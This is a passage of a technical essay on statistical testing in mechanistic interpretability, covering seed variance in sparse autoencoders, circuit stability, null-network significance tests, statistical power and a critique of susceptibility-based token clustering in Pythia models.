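Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 on single-latent probing between trained SAEs and their best random baseline. If they had run the five-dataset test only once for each SAE, a gap that size could easily be noise. They averaged over seeds, which makes it more credible.

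Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and evaluated every SAE at ten points in training. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including the five-dataset probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained only one seed per variant would have picked a winner largely at random.

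Two SAEs can also get similar scores without sharing latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The noise floor therefore needs to be measured separately for scores and for latents.

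### Circuits that change with the data

The results of circuit discovery depend on the examples a researcher uses, even though there is no SAE to retrain. Circuit discovery scores each connection in a model, called an edge, by how much it contributes to some behaviour, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. To score an edge exactly, researchers replace the value passing along it with the value from an altered input, such as one with a plural noun instead of a singular one, and measure the change in the output. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients.

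*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were naming the recipient of a gift, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was typically about half the average score. For the fast estimates, it often exceeded the average.

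The team then applied the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the original dataset until the new one is equally large, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all. They did this 100 times, found a circuit each time, and compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits)/(edges in at least one of them)

The average index was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. New datasets gave an average of 0.79 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, but the averages are not fully comparable because the team did not paraphrase the verb task. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

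Changing the settings had larger effects. On the task with years, one version of the method found 28 edges in the Llama chat model and another found 10. Their index was only 0.086, which implies that the circuits shared three edges, yet they departed from the full model's answers about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. The difference in size explains part of the low index, which could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. On the gift task, two settings gave an index of 0.071, but this is weaker evidence of instability because every circuit for that task and model was poor, departing from the model's answers on at least 69% of inputs.

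Better methods can reduce some of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a new way to score edges. The circuits it found from different samples of 1,000 examples overlapped with one another at least as much as those found by a leading existing method, and often more.

They also found that some variation that looks like noise comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the verb task fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The model evidently handles the templates differently. The circuits from Méloux and colleagues' paraphrased datasets may have agreed better because each dataset averaged over many sentences. A researcher who varies the template to measure a noise floor will count a real property of the model as noise, and may then dismiss real differences between models.

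### Neurons in retrained models

The studies of SAEs and circuits mostly hold the model fixed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provided an early measurement for retrained models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, comparing five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens.

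Among tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the best correlation found that way. They called a neuron universal if the excess, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

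Gurnee and colleagues chose to vary the seed because they considered it the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity they found between seeds is a rough upper limit on what to expect after larger changes. If only 2% of the neurons in a small model had a counterpart in a larger one, that would be weak evidence of an effect of size, since a new seed can have the same effect. It also wouldn't show that the models compute different things, because two networks can spread the same information over different neurons, just as two SAEs can divide one space in different ways.

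*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that neurons recurring across the models appear early, that over 80% of them still recur at later checkpoints, and that disabling them clearly worsens the models' predictions.

### A significance test against null networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for B null networks. The p-value is

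p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

The 1 in the numerator stands for the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same group as the null networks, and with 20 null networks it would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of null networks B, but a small B can't give strong evidence.

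The paper illustrates the need for it with a BERT that has random weights. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions in which the averages varied at each layer. Several of these directions correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than guessing. The correlations are the same kind of error as in the salmon scan, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's accuracy should instead be compared with accuracy on null networks, because random layers preserve information about the words.

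Trained BERT failed this test at every layer for sentiment and passed only in the middle layers for parts of speech. But the last layers of Pythia-160M passed it for the coordinates of places, scoring about 25 standard deviations above copies of the model with random layers.

Two trained models may both easily pass a comparison with a random network, so that comparison doesn't test whether they differ from each other. To test the difference between small and large models, researchers can shuffle the labels "small" and "large" among them and recompute the gap for every possible split. With three seeds per size there are 20 splits, and swapping the two labels leaves the size of the gap unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, which misses the 5% threshold. Four seeds per size can reach 2/70 ≈ 0.029, and five can reach 2/252 ≈ 0.008.

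### Four kinds of failure

A low p-value rules out only one possible reason for a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit changes when the researcher resamples the data | More data and seeds, and correction for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best linear probe can't fit a property that the network stores non-linearly | A wider range of possible explanations |
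| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | More kinds of intervention, or stricter limits on the explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe's accuracy serves as evidence that the network uses a property | A suitable null model, or a narrower claim |

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem because collecting more of the same data can't solve it. Two runs may keep returning different circuits because both fit the data.

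To make such ties visible, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to predict the answers to questions about the network, such as how the output changes if someone disables a certain neuron. The researcher states which questions count, which explanations are allowed and how to measure error. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

error of e = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

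where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations tie, the researcher should report all of them. Adding questions can break a tie between explanations that fit perfectly, while removing questions never can.

The paper answers five objections. One comes from researchers who expect better methods to solve these problems without a statistical framework. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. Wu and colleagues' results support both sides, since their method reduced the noise from resampling but did not remove the differences between templates.

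Others hold that a network implements one true algorithm. The paper replies that even if it does, a researcher still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations may help, but not when two circuits are equally simple. A fourth view is that explanations need only describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. The paper accepts this for purely descriptive claims, but a claim that some component carries out a step is about what would happen if someone changed that component. The last objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. The paper replies that a test of usefulness also needs a null model, because a useless explanation may do well by chance.

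These replies make a persuasive case for reporting nulls and uncertainty, but a less persuasive one for the whole framework, because a researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that researchers disclose the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems without a fixed range of inputs.

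### Many comparisons at once

False alarms add up over many tests, as in the salmon scan. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that 60 tests at the 5% level produce about three false alarms when there is nothing to find. Testing 32,000 latents at the same level would produce about 1,600. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports only the one with the largest gap has still run 20 tests.

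The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The k lowest values then count as findings. Suppose five tests give these results:

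| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

One finding is significant under the Bonferroni correction, and four are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni is stricter, so it is better for a claim where an error would have serious consequences, while Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable when searching for latents to examine further.

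Corrections also affect how many null networks a researcher needs. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so testing each layer with a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. That takes at least 239 null networks, so 100 would be too few. A researcher can use fewer by comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each null network. This requires only one test, and the best layer is selected the same way in every network.

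*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a related idea to individual latents. It uses knockoffs, artificial variables that correlate with the other latents just as the real ones do but carry no extra information about the task. A latent counts as a finding only if it clearly outperforms its knockoff. About 25% of the highly active latents from one layer did so, and the paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion goes too far, because a procedure that limits false alarms also leaves out real effects when the evidence for them is too weak.

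### When a test finds no difference

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. In the invented example, suppose the true gap is exactly 0.04 and only the method's own noise matters. With five runs per model, the test would detect the gap a little under half the time. A negative result is then about as likely as a positive one, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the models are the same.

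*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) ran into this problem when comparing training methods by their worst results. In one noisy setting, a test with five seeds found no significant difference, but with fifteen seeds the difference from each of four baselines was significant at p < 0.002. The team then simulated the test, assuming that the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad. With five seeds, the test's power was 0.33, so it would miss a real difference of that size about two-thirds of the time. Its power rose to 0.69 with ten seeds and 0.84 with fifteen.

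Researchers can estimate the number of runs in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds to measure the noise, and deciding on the smallest difference that would matter. For two independent groups, a common approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

runs per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation/smallest difference that matters)².

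Detecting a difference of 0.04 takes 9 runs when the standard deviation is 0.03, or about 10 after allowing for the small sample. Halving the difference to 0.02 quadruples the number of runs to about 36.

Low statistical power can make a bad method look sound. A method with very noisy output will rarely show a significant difference between two seeds of one model, so it passes that check easily, but it will also miss most differences between dissimilar models. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains each of its droplet-shape models from three seeds and correctly states that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not every effect.

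To argue that two models are the same, a researcher has to show that any difference is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin in advance, such as 0.02, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. In the example with five runs each, that interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.075, so the researcher can't claim that the models are equivalent. The earlier test did not establish a difference either, so the data are too noisy to support either claim and the researcher needs to collect more.

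*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) studies such questions with two public collections of retrained models, one with 1,000 seeds of a small image classifier and the other with 25 separately trained BERT models. The BERT collection also contains five fine-tuned versions of each model, but the paper uses only one per model because versions that share a starting model are not independent.

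## Do a method's groupings follow grammar and meaning or the surrounding characters?

A grouping can recur in every run and still have the wrong label. Suppose a method always puts the letters h, u and y together when they stand for variables in an equation. It may be grouping them because they are variables, or only because a multiplication sign comes just before each one. More runs can't show which explanation is right, because the multiplication sign is there every time.

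In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how each part of a language model responds when one token gets slightly more weight in the training data. They concluded from these groups that the model separates tokens "by function, not just identity". This is a strong claim, and they published the full list of groups, so readers can check it.

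### How a susceptibility vector is computed

Measuring the response directly would mean retraining the model for every token. A result from statistical physics offers a shortcut, because the response equals a covariance over slightly altered versions of the existing model. For a token y after the text x, and a part C of the model such as an attention head, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)].

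Here w stands for the altered weights. The loss ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w) is high when the model gives the token y a low probability, and L(w) is the average loss over the data. The term φ_C(w) is the rise in average loss when only the weights in C change.

For example, suppose three altered versions of one attention head raise the average loss by 1, 2 and 3 hundredths. In these versions, one token's loss exceeds the average by 2, 4 and 6 hundredths, and another's by 6, 4 and 2. In units of one ten-thousandth, the covariances are 2 and −2, so the susceptibilities are −2 and 2. Damage to this head hurts prediction of the first token more than prediction of the average token, and prediction of the second token less. Repeating this for all 32 parts of Pythia-14M gives each token in context a list of 32 numbers, its susceptibility vector.

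The altered weights come from a distribution centred on the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with a low loss and the second keeps them close to w*. Gordon and colleagues set nβ to 3 and γ to 300. Each step of their sampler moves the weights a little downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. They ran four such random walks with 100 draws and 55 steps between draws.

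### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

The team took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. The parts include computer code, legal opinions, medical abstracts, emails from the energy company Enron and machine-generated maths problems. After rescaling the vectors, the team linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer tokens heavier links.

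They then looked for groups with low conductance, the share of the members' total link weight that leads outside the group. If that total is 1,000 and 150 of it leads outside, the conductance is 0.15. The search starts from a random token and ranks the others by how often a random walk from that token visits them. It tries the top 20 as a group, then the top 21 and so on, and keeps the group with the lowest conductance. If that group contains nearly everything the walk can reach, the algorithm discards all those tokens as part of the dense main body of the data and starts again elsewhere.

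This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, so they cover at most about 64% of the data. The findings therefore apply to tokens that stand apart from the main body. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the team reviewed them by hand.

Gordon and colleagues expect tokens to cluster when they follow their contexts "for similar reasons". In their theory, these reasons are patterns in the data called modes, and the simplest mode is a pair of tokens that only occur together. By that definition, a preceding character can count as a reason. The theory would hold even if every cluster reflected neighbouring characters, so the claim about function needs separate evidence.

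### Sorting the published examples

If the claim is right, one token used in two roles should fall into different clusters, and different tokens in the same role should share a cluster. Gordon and colleagues give examples of both. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Modal verbs such as "will" and "must" form one cluster, and months and seasons form another.

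A susceptibility vector depends only on the token and the text before it. We can judge how much the examples prove by checking whether the text immediately before each token would be enough to produce the same grouping.

| Published example | Text just before the token | Enough to explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk for multiplication or italics | A number or variable; ordinary prose | Yes |
| Full stop as decimal point or end of a statement | A zero; a variable name | Yes |
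| Opening bracket of a function or an answer option | The function's name; the end of a question | Yes |
| Two zeros in a time or a hexadecimal number | A colon; the characters 0x | Yes |
| Dollar sign that starts or ends a formula | Prose; the formula | Mostly |
| Opening or closing quotation mark | Introductory words; the quoted words | Mostly |
| Variables h, u, y, o and w | A multiplication sign | Yes |
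| Exponents 4, 5, 6 and 7 | The exponent operator | Yes |
| "Second", "third" and "remainder" | "The", in a maths problem | Partly |
| "In", "It", "With" and "Since" | A full stop | Partly |
| "Will", "must", "should" and "would" | Many different subjects | No |
| "To", "on", "by" and "in" | Many different words | No |
| Months and seasons | "In", "until", "the" or a day of the month | No |

Accounting for the preceding text leaves little support for the first prediction. A method could also separate opening from closing quotation marks without information about their roles, because tokens in Pythia's vocabulary can include the space before them. An opening mark with its space would then be a different token from a closing mark without one.

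The printed examples fit the second prediction better. Those in the months cluster include "18 December", "until February 8" and "the July 14, 2011 hearing", which have little in common just before the month. Another cluster contains "he" and "his" after references to men, who may appear much earlier in the text. At the start of sentences, "However", "Thus" and "Furthermore" form one cluster, while "In", "At" and "Since" form another. Grammar can explain this division, but the preceding full stop can't, because both clusters share it.

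### Clusters that contradict the predictions

The full list also contains many clusters that fit the claim badly. Variables after a multiplication sign are split into one cluster for s and t, another for h, u, y, o and w, and a third for z. These letters have the same role and the same preceding character, so the split must come from the letters themselves or from something earlier in the text. The articles "a" and "an" also have separate clusters, even though they have the same grammatical function.

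Neighbouring text can also separate words with the same meaning. "Thus" and "therefore" are in one cluster when they open a sentence and in another when they follow a conjunction such as "and". The capital letter may contribute to the split.

Other clusters mix tokens that have different roles. A cluster of 71 tokens combines underscores that mark emphasis in forum posts with underscores that introduce subscripts in formulas. Another consists of full stops "playing various roles except the end of a sentence". A third groups "term" in phrases such as "n'th term" with "ories" in file paths that contain "theories". The only obvious connection is that the letters "th" appear shortly before both.

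Even the months cluster's printed examples include what appears to be a surname, from an Enron email about "Jill, Lynn and Steve January". The evaluation counted this example as fitting the theme, but a cluster that followed meaning in context should not include it.

That evaluation checked 30 examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. This is good evidence that the labels are broadly accurate, but a theme can itself be a character, such as the closing bracket of web-page tags, which 29 of 30 examples fitted. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even their most abstract clusters are "still quite low-level". Their 18 examples of higher-level clusters include variables after a multiplication sign and digits after a minus sign.

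### A stricter test

Tokens with the same role usually have similar neighbouring text, so a better test has to separate the effects of role and neighbouring text. For each token in context (the anchor), the researcher finds one token with the same role but different neighbours, and another with a different role but the same neighbours. The researcher then checks which of the two has a vector closer to the anchor's.

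| | Asterisk | "Will" |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Calculate 5 ∗ | The man who raised her will |
| Same role, different neighbours | Calculate n ∗ | The committee will |
| Different role, same neighbours | In chapter 5 ∗ | The lawyer read her will |

In the last row, the asterisk opens an italic title and "will" is a noun. Each column uses a single token, so the token itself can't determine the result. The earlier text has to make the token's role clear, because the model has no access to what follows. The test therefore can't use cases like "the old can", where "can" could be a verb or a noun.

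All three texts should also come from the same kind of source. If the anchor and its same-role partner both came from maths problems and the third text from a novel, a method could succeed by recognising maths problems. For the asterisks, all three texts could be posts from a maths forum, where people write both formulas and italics.

Suppose the distances for five anchors are:

| Anchor | Distance to same role | Distance to same neighbours | Closer |
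|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Role |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | Neighbours |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Role |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | Neighbours |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Role |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. A method that followed only roles would score 100%, and one that followed only the immediate neighbours would score 0%. Random vectors would score about 50%, so a score near 50% could mean the method mixes both influences or detects neither.

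Simple baselines make the score easier to interpret. One represents each token only by its identity. A second uses the last two characters before the token, and a third counts how often each character occurs in the last 40. None of them uses a neural network. In a larger invented experiment with 100 anchors of each kind, the number of wins for role might be:

| Representation | Asterisks | "Will" and similar words | Total |
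|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity, counting ties as half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Last two characters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character counts | 62 | 36 | 98 |
| Susceptibilities | 35 | 89 | 124 |

The total of 124 out of 200 combines two opposite results, so it should not be read as modest support for roles. Susceptibilities clearly follow the role for words like "will", but mostly follow the neighbours for asterisks. Character counts follow the role of asterisks much more often, perhaps because an equals sign earlier in the line shows that the text is a formula. If the anchors come from different documents, the standard error of the asterisk score of 35 is about 5, which puts the score well below 50. Researchers should therefore report each role separately.

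The second prediction needs a version with three different tokens. With "the committee will" as the anchor, "you must" has the same role and "the committee chair" has the same neighbours. This version should also include a baseline that describes each word by counts of the words that usually come before it. Such counts could group the months together without a neural network, since "in" and "on" often precede all of them. But the counts would give "January" the same description in a date and in a surname, so only a method that uses the context could tell the two apart.

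The baselines can also test the existing clusters. A researcher could link the same 780,000 tokens according to their identity and preceding characters, then compute each cluster's conductance in the new graph. If the cluster of variables after a multiplication sign had a conductance of 0.15 in the susceptibility graph and 0.10 in the character graph, the characters would explain it at least as well as the susceptibilities. If the cluster of months had 0.20 in the susceptibility graph and 0.85 in the character graph, the method would have found a grouping that the characters don't explain. Random groups are a much weaker comparison because their conductance is close to 1, and almost any shared feature would give a lower value.

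### Susceptibilities with random noise

Gordon and colleagues used a different baseline to test the sampling. They set nβ to 0, so the loss no longer affected which altered weights the sampler chose, and the weights followed a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. They kept the rest of the calculation the same.

| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
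| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variation along the single main direction | 71% | 87% |
| Opening and closing quotation marks | Separate clusters | No separate clusters |

With Gaussian noise, the 32 numbers in each vector were also more strongly correlated, so they carried less information about differences between parts of the model. The brackets that start opening and closing web-page tags had separate regions under the usual sampling, but these partly overlapped with Gaussian noise. These results support Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that the shape of the loss around the trained weights matters.

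The baseline does not test whether clusters follow roles, because both versions have access to the same tokens and preceding characters. The usual sampling may just capture the characters more precisely. Its clusters contain a greater variety of tokens, as expected if they were more abstract, but the variety is still small. An entropy of 1.23 corresponds to two or three equally common tokens, depending on the base of the logarithm. More than half as many clusters still appeared when the sampling did not depend on the loss.

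The sampling may be less local than it sounds. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined a closely related measure in Pythia-1B. Under the standard settings, the sampler changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions. When they held the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer affected the sampling, which depended only on the Gaussian. If the same were true of Pythia-14M, researchers would have to choose between studying a damaged model and using the baseline.

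That is uncertain, because Ji and colleagues used a much larger model and a different task, matching nested brackets. They also found that the shape of the loss carries real information when they measured it without altering predictions. Over training, changes in its steepness tracked changes in how much each part of the model mattered for the task (median rank correlation 0.51), though much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. A simple first check for susceptibilities would be to report how much the altered models' predictions differ from the original's.

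### What agreement with a second method is worth

Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with latents from existing SAEs. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs for three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 latents per layer. They checked up to 30 examples from each cluster and counted a latent as a match if it was unusually active on the token in question in at least 80% of them. To count as unusually active, a latent's activation had to exceed 0.1 and be in the top tenth of its own values within a window of about 60 tokens. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

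To check that the matches were specific, the team measured how often each matching latent was active on examples from 20 other clusters. The rate was nearly always below 5%. For the cluster of true-or-false answers to maths problems, the latent was active on 90% of the cluster's own examples and 0.2% of examples from the other clusters.

This control doesn't show whether a latent responds to a token's role or just its characters. A latent that responds to every opening bracket would match a cluster of brackets after function names, but would rarely be active on 20 random clusters, because most of those contain other tokens. The control should instead use clusters of the same token in other roles. The published list suggests that this matters, since one latent is the match for four different clusters of the word "and". Another is the match for five clusters with no clear connection, including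 the word "Let" at the start of maths problems, the letter D in a function name and part of Enron's email addresses.

There were also 98,304 latents to choose from, so some matches may be due to chance. It would help to compare the match rate for groups built only from tokens and their preceding characters. If half of those groups also had a match, the 50.8% would not be evidence in favour of susceptibilities.

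The value of agreement depends on whether the two methods are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all clusters follow roles and half follow only characters, and that 55% of the role clusters have a matching latent. If the SAE rarely responds to characters alone, perhaps 5% of the character clusters have a match too. A match then raises the probability that a cluster follows a role from 50% to

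0.55/(0.55 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

But if SAEs respond to characters as readily as susceptibilities do, 45% of the character clusters might have a match. The probability is then only 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45) = 55%, and the researcher learns almost nothing from the match.

The second case seems closer to the truth. Both models learned from the same text and use the same tokens, and Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs find latents for individual tokens even in networks with random weights. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gordon and colleagues describe the match as "validating that both methods recover similar structure". That is reasonable if it means only that the outputs resemble each other. In the paper itself, they warn against reading too much into the match rate, though mainly because latents and clusters divide up text differently.

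Comparing a method's results with a known answer is more informative than comparing them with those of another unproven method. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) takes the first approach by adapting susceptibilities to Turing machines, simple theoretical computers whose internal structure is known exactly.

### Word pairs and shared tokens

A related method compares tokens directly with one another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate how giving one piece of text more weight in training would affect the model's loss on another. For tokens i and j, the influence is

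BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i(w), ℓ_j(w)].

The formula resembles the one for susceptibilities, but a second token replaces the part of the model. If the same changes to the weights make both tokens harder to predict, the model probably relies on some of the same weights to predict both.

In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest connections include "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The words in each pair share few or no characters, so they are better evidence of grouping by meaning than variables after a multiplication sign. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method ranks a synonym above a word that only looks similar.

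Kreer and colleagues also searched for the whole training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's statement about its objectives, again in Pythia-2.8B. The top passages mostly contained the same tokens as the statement, such as full stops and "to", or closely related ones, such as "service" and "services". They conclude that token overlap accounts for much of the influence in small models, which fits earlier work that found more abstract similarities in larger ones.

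Both findings can be true of the same model. Two passages with five full stops each have 25 pairs of full stops between them. If each of those pairs has a correlation of 0.3 and the only pair of synonyms has 0.6, the full stops contribute 7.5 to the total and the synonyms 0.6. A fair test of meaning would leave out pairs of identical tokens, and probably pairs with the same stem.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets and word endings, and averaged the influence between classes at different points in the training of Pythia models. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. Identical tokens can't explain the reversal, because the averages left out pairs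 in which the same token appeared in two classes.

Neighbouring text may still explain some of their other results. Lee and colleagues found that closing brackets became linked to word endings, and opening brackets to parts of words that are not endings. Gordon and colleagues print a version of this classification in which a word ending is a token followed by a space, a bracket or a formatting mark. Under that definition, closing brackets often come right after word endings, so the link may reflect position more than a shared role.

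Plausible pairs also don't guarantee accurate predictions. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages, then checked how well each method predicted the copies' losses on other passages. The average rank correlation was 0.110 for Bayesian influence functions, even with the best settings from a wide search, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC, an established method, and 0.198 for a simple comparison of gradients. On an image classifier, Bayesian influence functions matched EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models. Gordon and colleagues' clusters rely on the same kind of sampling in the same model.

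### Labels that hold in only one dataset

A label that fits a neuron on one dataset can also fail on another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the examples that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT concerned song meanings in one dataset and dated events in another. This neuron was not unusual, since the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

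They distinguish three kinds of concept that such a neuron can represent. A global concept becomes more common as one moves along a direction in activation space from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences that doesn't become more common along any direction.

They tested for the first two by checking whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the question-answering passages from Wikipedia. Only 5.9% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in both. Given the separate rates, about 3% would do so by chance if the datasets were unrelated. BERT therefore seems to have some global concepts, but most of the trends did not carry over from one dataset to the other.

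The susceptibility clusters have a similar weakness, because many of their labels refer to a single source, most often the machine-generated maths problems. These problems repeat the same few phrases, so it can be almost impossible to separate a token's role from its position or the character before it. One cluster's label describes opening brackets after function names in algebra problems, yet some of its five printed examples come from medical abstracts. The cluster may represent a more general role than its label suggests, or it may simply collect brackets. To find out, a researcher could write the label from the maths problems alone and use it to predict which brackets in the medical abstracts belong to the cluster.

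## What does following the same tokens across model sizes show?

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and change the model. If a method groups January with March in a small language model, the researcher can give a larger model the same sentences and check whether the method still groups the two months together.

The procedure starts with a fixed list of tokens in context. The models should share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise one model may receive a double space as one token and another as two. They should also share their training data, because otherwise differences in that data may explain differences between the models. The Pythia models meet both conditions. The researcher runs the method on each model and records which groups persist, which dissolve and which appear only at larger sizes. Groups taken from the small model can only persist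 or dissolve, so the researcher also has to start from the larger model's groups to find new ones.

The comparison has to use groups of tokens that lie close together in each model, because the vectors can't be compared position by position. Gordon and colleagues measured 32 parts of Pythia-14M and 410 parts of Pythia-1.4B, so each token has 32 numbers in one model and 410 in the other. Even if the vectors were the same length, the same position could refer to heads that do different things. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four versions of one small model that differ only in their seed. In one version, the seventh and eighth heads in the second layer continue repeated sequences, while in another the first head in that layer does.

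### Patterns that seem to appear at 160 million parameters

Researchers have compared plots of susceptibility vectors for several Pythia models. The double spaces between answer options in multiple-choice maths problems form a group in the 160M model but not in the 70M model, as if the smaller model had not learned the format. At 160M, commas also divide into two lobes, one of which contains commas from lists. The characters `="` follow "class" in web pages and "ref-type" in the source files of medical articles, and the plots separate these two uses at 160M but not at 70M. Multiplication signs, by contrast, form a clear streak in the 14M and 70M models and a more diffuse one in larger models.

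People read these patterns off two-dimensional pictures made with UMAP, a program that arranges points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions and keeps near neighbours close where possible. Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP does not preserve the large-scale arrangement of the data and draws points at a roughly even density even when the real density varies. It can also produce misleading clusters if the user sets the number of neighbours too low. They redrew their own plots with that number set from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. Gordon and colleagues treat their UMAP plots as illustrations and base no claim on them alone.

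The clusters they found in Pythia-14M, using the full vectors, make it doubtful that these patterns first appear at 160M. Two of the clusters contain double spaces between multiple-choice options. Another contains =" after "ref-type", and a fourth contains =" after attribute names in web code. So two of the distinctions missing from the 70M plot are already present in the 14M model, which has a fifth as many parameters. The 70M model may be a real exception, or the plots may hide groups that a clustering algorithm would find. One SAE latent from the 70M model matches one of the double-space clusters, but this is weak evidence of hidden groups because the same latent also matches clusters of markup from medical articles.

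### Checking a plot against the model's predictions

A model's loss on the double spaces (−log p, as in the susceptibility formula) tests directly whether it has learned the format. In an invented example, the average losses might be:

| Tokens | 70M | 160M | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double spaces between answer options | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
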